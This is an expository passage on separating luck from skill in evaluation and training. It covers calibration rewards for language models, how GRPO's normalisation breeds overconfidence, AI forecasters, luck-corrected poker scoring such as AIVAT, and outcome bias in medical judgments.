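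They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. They also trained a copy on right-or-wrong rewards alone. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To measure it, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence in a band and the share of its answers that were right.

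| Trained and tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing facts | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Questions with missing facts | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On the first task, the other model's error of 0.37 equals the share of questions it got wrong, as would happen if its stated confidence were always 100%. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

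The paper's claim that ordinary training harms calibration held on six unfamiliar sets of questions, where calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after it. On the task used for training, however, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model answered more questions correctly.

RLCR's error on the unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A separate model trained only to judge whether answers were right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the original task and 0.24 on the unfamiliar questions. Asking the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its error on the original task from 0.37 to 0.34.

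A doctor often needs several possible diagnoses, with a probability for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to sets of answers and trained a model to name three conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. The model's sets contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. But its first choice was right only 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the single-answer model.

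### How GRPO undoes a good scoring rule

A proper scoring rule can still produce overconfidence if the training method distorts the rewards, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation did in the experiments of Bereket and Leskovec. For attempt i, GRPO calculates

advantage = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

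The division is fairly harmless in mathematics, where a given answer always earns the same mark. It changes how strongly a group affects the model, but the better answer in a group still gets the higher advantage. When results depend on chance, the system has to learn from the average over many groups, and the division changes how much each group counts towards that average.

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. Half of the forecasts in a group are 70 percent and half are 90 percent, and the reward is the log score.

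| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, without division | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The bolder forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't, so on average training should make it less likely. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss the same size. The score then depends only on which forecast was closer to the result, as in the training of Phi-4, and that favours the bolder one. The squared-error rule would give the same +0.4.

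Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for larger and more varied groups. If the event has probability p, the average advantage of forecasting q is about

p × (r(q, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(q, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀

where r(q, 1) is the reward for saying q when the event happens and r(q, 0) is the reward when it doesn't. The averages μ₁ and μ₀ and the spreads σ₁ and σ₀ describe the group's rewards in each case. Without the two spreads, the formula gives the true advantage.

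The bias and the gap between the spreads, σ₁ and σ₀, reinforce each other. While the model's forecasts are scattered evenly from 1 to 99 percent, σ₁ and σ₀ are about equal and the bias is negligible. As training concentrates the forecasts around 70 percent, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which favours overconfidence. The forecasts then rise, which widens the gap and strengthens the bias.

Larger groups don't help, because every forecast in a group is scored against the same single result. Bereket and Leskovec's simulations showed the bias even with 1,000 forecasts in each group.

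They first tested the prediction on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. A very simple model chose a forecast between 1 and 99 percent for each category. With the division, its forecasts ended at 1 percent for every category with a rate below one half and 99 percent for every category with a rate above one half. The second experiment used the language model Qwen3-4B on the gene-perturbation task described earlier.

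| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

RLOO and PPO are policy-gradient methods that don't divide by the group's spread. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent. It hardly differs between methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

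Removing the division was enough to fix the error in the artificial experiment, which is strong evidence that the division caused it. The size of the error on the gene data depends partly on when training stopped. GRPO's reward on separate validation questions began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where its forecasts would settle. A developer who stopped when that reward began to fall might have got a less overconfident model.

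### Eight attempts at the reckless treatment

In groups of two, with chance affecting each attempt independently, the division made a system favour the reckless treatment. Groups of eight do little better. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at treating the second patient. Four leave the patient alone and earn 40 each. The other four use the reckless treatment, which earns 120 with probability 0.99 and −10,000 with probability 0.01.

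| | No disaster | One disaster | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups | 96.1% | 3.9% | |
| Average advantage of the reckless treatment, without division | +40 | −1,225 | −10.6 |
| Average advantage of the reckless treatment, with division | +1 | −0.37 | +0.95 |

(The last column includes the roughly one group in 1,700 with two or more disasters.)

In a group without a disaster, the rewards average 80 with a standard deviation of 40, so each reckless attempt gets +1. A single disaster lowers the average to −1,185 but raises the standard deviation to about 3,332. The disastrous attempt gets −2.65, and the three lucky ones get +0.39 each because they beat the group's average. The four reckless attempts average only −0.37.

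Making the disaster worse would hardly change this. In a group of eight, no result can be more than about 2.65 standard deviations from the average, so even an unlimited loss would lower the −0.37 only to −0.38. The expected push is therefore about +0.95 towards the reckless treatment, which is worth 21.2 less than doing nothing. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected push would be away from the reckless treatment, as it should be.

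Very large groups would help, because each attempt has its own chance of a disaster and fewer groups would have none. But even with 500 attempts per group, half of them reckless, 8 percent of groups would contain no disaster, enough for the average push to still favour the reckless treatment.

Removing the division can make training unstable, because rare large losses then produce very large updates. Some developers drop the division for other reasons. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, left it out because it amplifies noise when rewards can take many values.

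### Forecasters trained on real events

Real forecasting questions are a harder test because each event, such as an election, happens only once, so luck has to average out across different questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of the squared error. It saw the questions in chronological order and each only once, because repeated training would have taught it the results.

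With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 percent. Without the division, only 7.9 percent were that extreme. Extreme forecasts can be right, since some events are nearly certain, but the model gave a probability of zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press event, which was unlikely but possible. The result supports a prediction by Bereket and Leskovec, who had calculated that the squared-error reward would produce the same bias as the log score but hadn't trained a model with it.

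Removing the division by the spread also made some answers switch between English and Chinese or break down into fragments, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for this. They then trained on 10,000 real questions and 100,000 generated ones, and tested on 1,265 later questions. ReMax, another method in the table, subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by the spread.

| Forecaster | Average squared error | Calibration error |
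|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained versions clearly improved on the original model. The combined ReMax forecasts also beat those of o1, a much larger model, by a statistically significant margin, though combining seven forecasts probably helped. Neither version was as accurate as the market, but simulated bets against Polymarket's prices using the ReMax forecasts made $52 on stakes of $433. Almost all of that profit came from questions where the market's odds were close to fifty-fifty.

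Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic used a similar recipe on a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 questions with a squared-error reward and no division. On a scale where always saying 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Training was also steadier with the squared error than with the log score, perhaps because the squared error's penalties are limited.

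The gain may be somewhat overstated. The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran until December 2025, so the model could have picked up hints about how some test events turned out. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions asked after the last training question had been settled.

Training on events that haven't happened yet rules out such hints. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models search the web each evening and forecast events due the next day, then gave them squared-error rewards once the results were in. Over eight days, the models' accuracy and calibration generally improved. Han and colleagues trained with GRPO and don't mention removing the division, so their result may be evidence against the idea that the division always causes overconfidence. But eight days may have been too short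 for the feedback loop to develop.

Learning to forecast may also make a model less likely to bluff about facts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on questions generated from daily news. It forecast about as well as gpt-oss-120b, which had not had this training. After training, it also hallucinated less on SimpleQA, the factual questions Kalai and colleagues used in their experiment. The developers' post *OpenForecaster* reports that the model's improvement in calibration carried over to tests of science and general knowledge.

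## Poker: taking the luck out of the result

A forecaster can let luck average out over thousands of questions, but chance plays such a large part in poker that thousands of hands may not be enough. Players and researchers have therefore developed ways to judge play that don't depend on who won the money.

Researchers have mostly studied two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer reveals up to five shared cards. After each round of dealing, players can bet any amount they have. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. Players usually count their winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

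### How little a match reveals

In April and May 2015, the program Claudico played four of the top specialists in no-limit Texas hold 'em at a casino in Pittsburgh. Ganzfried (2015), who helped create Claudico, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that each of them played 20,000 hands. The program lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. Yet even after 80,000 hands, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

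In their simulations of the game, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. Over 80,000 hands, that gives a standard error of about 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, so a loss of 9 big blinds per 100 hands is only about two standard errors from zero. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. With the same standard deviation, a player that good would have a 39 percent chance of being behind after 5,000 hands and a 14 percent chance after 80,000.

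A later match, which the program Libratus won against four professionals, did give a statistically significant result, but it took 120,000 hands (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021). Dong Kim, who had also played Claudico, lost the least, but *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) cautions that luck affected the results too much to compare the four professionals. The same problem arises when language models play. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 tournaments. Claude clearly won chips and Kimi clearly lost them, but the results were not enough to rank the four models in the middle reliably.

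Poker players use the word "resulting" for the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Annie Duke, a former professional, writes in *Thinking in Bets* (2018) that when she was starting out, experienced players warned her against it and told her not to change her strategy just because a few hands had gone badly.

### One call, several standards

Suppose a player has to pay 100 to call, and the pot will then hold 300. There will be no more betting, but one shared card is still to come. Based on her opponent's betting, she judges that there is a 75 percent chance his hand is weaker than hers and a 25 percent chance it is stronger. She will win 80 percent of the time against the weaker hands and 20 percent against the stronger ones.

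Her overall chance of winning is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 percent, so calling is worth 0.65 × 300 − 100 = +95 on average, while folding is worth 0. But someone who knows more than she does will value the call differently.

| What the judge knows | Value of calling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the player knew | +95 | Call |
| The opponent's cards, if they are weaker | +140 | Call |
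| The opponent's cards, if they are stronger | −40 | Fold |
| The opponent's cards and the next card | +200 or −100 | Call only if it wins |

Subjectively, she ought to call. The order of the deck is already fixed, so the bottom row shows what she objectively ought to do. Folding is worth 0 whatever the cards are, so if she calls, the result shows whether calling was objectively best. That makes it tempting in poker to judge a decision by its result.

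The middle rows correspond to a well-known standard from David Sklansky's *The Theory of Poker*. Under his "fundamental theorem of poker", players make a mistake whenever they play a hand differently from how they would have played it if they could see the opponent's cards. By that standard, calling against a stronger hand is a mistake that costs 40, even though any sensible player would call. The standard removes the luck of the next card but not the luck of what the opponent was holding.

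As in Jill's case, a player who tries to minimize her average mistake will still choose sensibly. Calling costs her 40 a quarter of the time, an average of 10, while folding costs her 140 three-quarters of the time, an average of 105.

Counting how often a play is a mistake doesn't show whether it is profitable. Suppose the opponent has the stronger hand three times in five. Calling is then a mistake 60 percent of the time, but it still earns 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × (−40) = +32 on average. A player who reviewed her old hands and gave up any play that was usually a mistake would stop making this call. With these numbers, she should fold only if she thinks the chance that her opponent has a stronger hand is above about 78 percent.

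### How AIVAT corrects a score

Burch and colleagues wanted to measure how good a player is without waiting for hundreds of thousands of hands. Their method, AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), starts from the chips that the player won or lost in a hand and makes a correction for each chance event, such as the deal of a card:

1. Estimate what the player's position would be worth after each card that could have come.
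2. Subtract the estimate for the card that did come.
3. Add the average of all the estimates, weighted by the odds of each card.

As a formula, simplified slightly, this is

score = result + Σ (Σ p(a) × v(a) − v(a*))

The outer sum runs over the chance events in the hand, and the inner sum runs over the possible outcomes a of each event. Each outcome has a known probability p(a), and v(a) is the estimated value of the player's position after it. The outcome that occurred is a*. A lucky card makes the player's position worth more than average, so the correction lowers the score, and it raises the score when the card is unlucky.

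The call against a stronger hand wins 20 percent of the time. The position is worth +200 after a winning card and −100 after a losing one, but a poor evaluator might estimate these values at +150 and −50.

| | Winning card (20%) | Losing card (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | +200 | −100 | −40 |
| Estimated value | +150 | −50 | −10 |
| Correction | −160 | +40 | 0 |
| Corrected score | +40 | −60 | −40 |

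The correction averages zero even though both estimates are wrong. Each time, it adds the average of the estimates and subtracts one of them. Over many hands, the subtracted estimates average the same as the amount added, so the corrected score is unbiased. Burch and colleagues also say that players can't make themselves look better by changing their play to suit the method.

Better estimates only reduce the luck that remains. Here the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 300 to 100. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the spread, so cutting the spread to a third cuts the number of hands to a ninth. With perfect estimates, the score would be −40 whichever card came. If the opponent's hand were also dealt at random with known odds of three to one, a further correction for that deal would bring every score to +95.

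An earlier method, MIVAT, corrects only for the luck of the cards. Good poker players also act partly at random, which adds another source of luck. A player who bluffs with a weak hand one time in ten may happen to do it just when the opponent is strong. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, AIVAT treats that player's choices as chance events and corrects for them too. It also averages over the other private cards the player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way. It does not need to know the opponent's strategy.

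Burch and colleagues compared MIVAT and AIVAT on a million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em. MIVAT cut the standard deviation by 18 percent. AIVAT cut it from about 13 big blinds to 4, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. This was a fairly severe test, because the value estimates came from a very simplified version of the game in which most card situations were indistinguishable. At that rate, about 8,000 hands would have been as informative as the 80,000 played against Claudico.

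AIVAT evaluates players rather than individual decisions. If its values were exact and it corrected for every card and every action, each hand would get the same score, the player's true average. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) confirmed this in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker made for research, where 200 hands all got the same score apart from rounding errors. A foolish bluff that a player makes one time in ten lowers that average, but the hand in which it happens scores no worse than the others. To find the bluff, someone would have to compare the estimated value of bluffing with that of the player's other options.

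### AIVAT in use

*DeepStack* (2017) used AIVAT to test the DeepStack program against 33 professionals from 17 countries. The researchers asked each professional to play 3,000 hands, and AIVAT could give statistically significant results even from matches that short.

Three years later, Dong Kim played 7,500 hands against another program and was paid according to his luck-adjusted score. He received $1 per hand, plus or minus 5 cents for each big blind per 100 hands he won or lost, but never less than $0.75 or more than $2. Kim could see how many chips he had won, but because his pay depended on the adjusted score, he didn't know exactly how well he was doing.

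The correction can change who seems to have won. The program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals at six-player tables and lost an average of 7 big blinds per 100 hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that its win rate with AIVAT was +4.8. The standard error was 8.8 for the raw figure and 2.5 for the corrected one, so bad luck could easily account for the difference.

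Evaluators now use AIVAT on language models. Provost and colleagues had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands against a program far stronger than any human. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after correction. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, too close to GPT-5.3 for the test to separate them. GPT-4 lost 136, about twice as much as a player who always folded. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, which lost 13.2 on its own and 5.7 when it had detailed advice written by expert players. Over 5,000 uncorrected hands, luck alone would typically move a result by about 18, more than enough to hide that improvement of 7.5.

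A score can miss bad play even when luck has been removed from it. Provost and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against a random opponent but could lose every time to one who noticed the habit. Their poker program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a model's score doesn't include how much its predictable habits would lose against an opponent who did. They suspect these losses would be large, because the models mix their actions much less than good play requires.

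### What can go wrong

AIVAT is provably unbiased for any value estimates fixed before the cards are dealt. Kim and Sandholm show that choosing them afterwards can distort the result. Suppose the player in the example calls against a stronger hand and wins. An evaluator who has seen this could set the estimates at −1,000 after a winning card and 0 after a losing one. The average estimate is −200, so the correction is −200 + 1,000 = +800 and the hand scores +1,000. If the evaluator had fixed these estimates in advance, they would have introduced no bias, because a loss would have scored −300 and the average score would still have been −40.

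Kim and Sandholm did this systematically with the Pluribus hands. When they tuned the estimates to make the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because every chip won is lost by another player. They then tuned the estimates separately for each player, once to show a win and once to show a loss, and got overwhelming statistical significance for both results for every player. They know of no published use of AIVAT that made this error, and they say the original Pluribus results were correct. But an evaluator could make the error by accident, for example by training the estimates on the hands being scored.

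Bad estimates fixed in advance don't bias the result, but they can add noise. One set that Kim and Sandholm trained on a small sample raised the standard error for Pluribus from 8.8 to 9.9. They reduced the error to 7.5 by giving less weight to hands on which the estimates were uncertain. This can introduce bias, but they estimated it at only 0.3. None of their versions came close to the 2.5 that Pluribus's creators had achieved, because Kim and Sandholm didn't have the program's strategy and could correct only for luck in the cards.

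Li, Chen and Huang loosen the rule about fixing the estimates by letting them improve during a match, as long as those used for a hand depend only on earlier hands. To guard against evaluators stopping a match at a convenient moment, they use a type of confidence interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. In their simulation, evaluators who kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result found an effect 61 percent of the time when there was none.

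In 71,439 hands played by language models, AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54, much more than in the original tests. To measure a win rate to within one big blind per hand, an evaluator without AIVAT needed 74 times as many hands. That target is far too loose to separate good players, because one big blind per hand, or 100 per 100 hands, is twenty times a strong professional's win rate. The 74-fold figure also comes from an interval that is only approximately valid. With corrected scores, it wrongly excluded the true average about 12 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With a stricter type of interval, an evaluator without AIVAT needed only about 1.4 times as many hands.

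### Removing luck from training

Training needs a different correction from evaluation. AIVAT can average out the player's own choices when evaluating a player, but training has to identify which of those choices were good. The correction used in training should remove luck from the reward and keep the effect of the action.

The hindsight baselines of Mesnard and colleagues, which can allow for facts like Megan's skill at football, do part of this.

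Suppose a system in the poker player's position calls half the time and folds half the time. Whichever it does, its designer can look at the next card and the opponent's hand afterwards. The system's average result is 47.5 overall, but for a given deal it is 100 if the call would have won and −50 if it would have lost. The table shows the advantage that training gives to calling.

| Method | Call wins (65%) | Call loses (35%) | Average |
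|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | +152.5 | −147.5 | +47.5 |
| Hindsight baseline | +100 | −50 | +47.5 |
| Averaging over the known odds | +47.5 | +47.5 | +47.5 |

All three methods are right on average. The hindsight baseline halves the gap between winning and losing, but it still rewards a lucky call and punishes an unlucky one. This is because it compares calling with folding on the same deal, which in effect scores each call by the objective ought. It can fully remove luck that affects every action equally, as Megan's skill might, but not luck that matters only if the system calls. Averaging over the odds removes both kinds, so the sound call gets the same credit every time.

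Designers often don't know in advance which later events are safe to use. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one neural network to summarise the whole attempt in a way that helps predict the reward, and another to predict from that summary which action the system took. Training penalises summaries that make the second prediction more accurate. Without the penalty, the summary could reveal the action, and training would then attribute every result to luck and teach the system nothing.

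They tested the method on a game in which the system can pick up a key, collect ten apples and then open a door, which earns 1 if it has the key. In one version, the apples were either all worth 1 or all worth 10, chosen at random for each attempt, so the total reward varied by far more than the door was worth. An ordinary method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80 percent chance of opening the door, while the hindsight method learned quickly and reliably. When apples were always worth 1, both methods solved the game. In a simpler task with almost no noise, the hindsight method did slightly worse than the ordinary one, because its summaries still contained some information about the action, so it counted part of the system's skill as luck.

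*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* replays each attempt in a simulator with some of the actions changed and compares the results. It then divides the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each action's effect over many combinations of changes to the others. Ideally, the luck stays the same in the replay. In one example, a coin toss adds 0 or 100 to the reward and the system's action adds 0 or 1. Separate attempts can differ by about 100 because of the toss, but with the same toss, the two actions always differ by 1. The working method only partly achieves this, because it reuses the recorded luck only while the replay is in the same situation and takes the same action as the original attempt, and otherwise draws new luck.

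The paper's main test separates skill from luck. The system makes about 100 choices in a row, and the first one selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last choice earns either 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides between rewards of about the same size, and nothing the system does afterwards affects the reward, so its later choices deserve no credit if it wins. The best policy takes the skill branch and earns 1, compared with an average of one half on the luck branch.

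As with the apples, separating luck from skill helped only when the rewards were very noisy. Without added noise, several rival methods matched or beat the new one. The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over a whole attempt, this adds up to a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the two branches differ by only about 0.5 in reward. With this noise, the new method beat all ten rivals, and REINFORCE and PPO failed. In another test, where only the first of 100 choices mattered and the noise was even larger, the new method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58 percent for REINFORCE and 5 percent for PPO.

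These tasks are small and artificial. In the test with one important choice, the new method needed a quarter as many attempts as PPO, but the replay doubled the number of steps in each attempt, so the method used half as many steps in total. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier situation, so it can't learn directly from real patients.

### Known odds

Poker suits these corrections unusually well. The rules fix the odds of every card, a program's designers can record the probability of each of its actions, and players can repeat the game thousands of times from the same starting position. The worst case is also known, because nobody can lose more in a hand than the chips in front of them. The designer of a simulated task has much the same advantages. Sakib, for example, knew that a quarter of the eligible tool calls would fail because he had set the rate himself.

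For most decisions outside games, nobody can calculate the exact odds as they can with a deck of cards. Hospitals that adjust their results for how ill their patients were have to estimate the odds from past cases, and companies that pay managers for beating their competitors have to assume that the competitors had similar luck.

Mistaken odds are more dangerous than mistaken values because the corrections no longer average zero. Suppose an evaluator has perfect value estimates for the call against a stronger hand, but uses a 30 percent chance of winning instead of the true 20 percent. The corrected score is 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × (−100) = −10 on every hand, when the true value is −40. The scores look precise because they don't vary, but playing more hands would never bring them closer to −40.

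## Medicine: judging the decision by what was known

When people judge whether a doctor chose well, they usually know what happened to the patient. Knowing the outcome changes their verdict even when it adds no new information about the decision.

### The same operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The two versions appeared far apart in the list, and the students rated each on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions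 reminded them to rate the thinking behind the decision.

| Operation | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver | Physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver | Patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Across all the matched cases, including decisions about medical tests, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The design may have understated the effect, because many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

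The experiment works only because the students had all the information the physician had. If a patient dies and the people judging the physician don't know what she knew about the risk, the death is some evidence that the risk was high and that she should have seen it, so it would be reasonable to rate her decision lower. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by telling the students the risk. This also separates outcome bias from *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think after an event that it was likely all along.

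Students might still have assumed that the physician knew more or had performed the surgery badly. In a later experiment, the instructions therefore said that the physician had no further relevant information and that other hospital staff performed the procedure. Good results still raised the ratings, though only by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. They also raised predictions of the physician's future competence by 3.4 points out of 100.

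Students showed the same pattern when they judged gambles for money. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300 on a fair roulette wheel. Students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. They were partly judging him by whether he made the choice that was best in hindsight, which is what he objectively ought to have done.

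In the last experiment, outcome bias led people to trust the worse decision-maker. Students read about a classmate who drew two cards, with a red card winning $20 for both of them. The first card came from a mystery deck with an unknown mix of colours, and the second from an ordinary deck. The classmate switched decks whether the first card won or lost, but switching made more sense after a loss, because the first card was evidence about the mystery deck's mix. Yet among students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

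### Whether people think results should count

Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, although they had taken it into account, and one was unsure. In the experiment with the stricter instructions, 29 of 33 students said that outcomes should not affect their rating of the decision, and the 2.9-point shift is based on their ratings alone.

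In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues publicly registered their plan, then repeated the heart-surgery question online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version and had to answer questions about the facts correctly before rating the decision.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
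| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of ratings within them, and a d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The original figures for these two cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but they are only roughly comparable because the students in the original study rated both versions.

The replication confirmed the shift in ratings but not the claim that most people consider it a mistake. Participants were asked whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and their average answer was about 4.3. Only 44 said that they definitely or probably should not. The students in the original study had rated cases that differed only in outcome, which perhaps made it easier for them to see that outcomes were irrelevant.

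This makes it harder to say how much of the effect is bias. Someone who thinks results should count may have taken "evaluate the decision" to mean "say how it worked out". The 44 are the better test because they departed from their own standard. They rated the decision at 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, an effect size of 0.64 (95 percent interval 0.21 to 1.08). The bias is probably real in this group, but its size is uncertain.

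### Doctors judging other doctors

Medical training does not remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

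Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, these reviewers did not know the odds, so they could reasonably have taken a permanent injury as a sign that the care was worse than the summary suggested. That inference was mistaken here because the researchers had invented half of the injuries, but the reviewers could not have known that. Every case ended in some harm, so the study does not show how the reviewers would have rated the same care if the patient had been fine.

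*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* asked 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, to rate the care in four cases, which were presented with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. In three cases, ratings were lower after a bad outcome than after a good one or none. The exception was a headache case written as an example of excellent care. Outcome bias may affect ratings less when the care is clearly excellent, but one case is weak evidence.

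The closest parallel to a reward in reinforcement learning comes from *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners marked trainees' reasoning about ambiguous diagnoses. The two versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which described how the patient fared. The average mark out of ten was 6.26 after a good result and 5.25 after a bad one, and a mark of 5 or less counted as insufficient. The supervisors also made more negative comments after bad results. The result affected their marks even though most of their feedback was about the trainee's process.

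### What doctors do after a bad result

The experiments so far looked at how people judge other people's decisions. Two large studies of medical records examined whether doctors change their own practice after one patient does badly.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin lowers the risk of a stroke but can cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) identified 530 Ontario doctors who had a patient on warfarin admitted to hospital with a major bleed, and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and after. For each doctor, they compared the last of these other patients treated before the bleed with the first treated after it.

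The share of patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5 to 41.9 percent. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the odds of a prescription were 21 percent lower, though the 95 percent interval just reached no change. Among patients treated three to six months after the bleed, the odds were 40 percent lower, equivalent to a fall in the share prescribed warfarin from 48 to about 36 percent. The odds were still 28 percent lower nine months to a year after the bleed.

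Choudhry and colleagues also studied 704 doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin. These doctors' warfarin prescribing barely changed, from 36.9 to 35.9 percent. One explanation is that doctors regret harm from something they did more than harm from something they left undone. But the study could reliably detect only fairly large increases, of about 30 percent or more in the odds of prescribing it. The estimated odds for later months were 22 and 23 percent higher, which could be a real but smaller effect or just chance.

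Records can't prove that the bleed caused the change, but the same doctors' prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, another type of heart drug, did not change after the bleed, which suggests that it did. The study measured prescriptions, so it does not show whether any patient had a stroke as a result. Some patients probably lost protection they needed, since about 92 percent were at high risk of stroke by the guidelines of the time.

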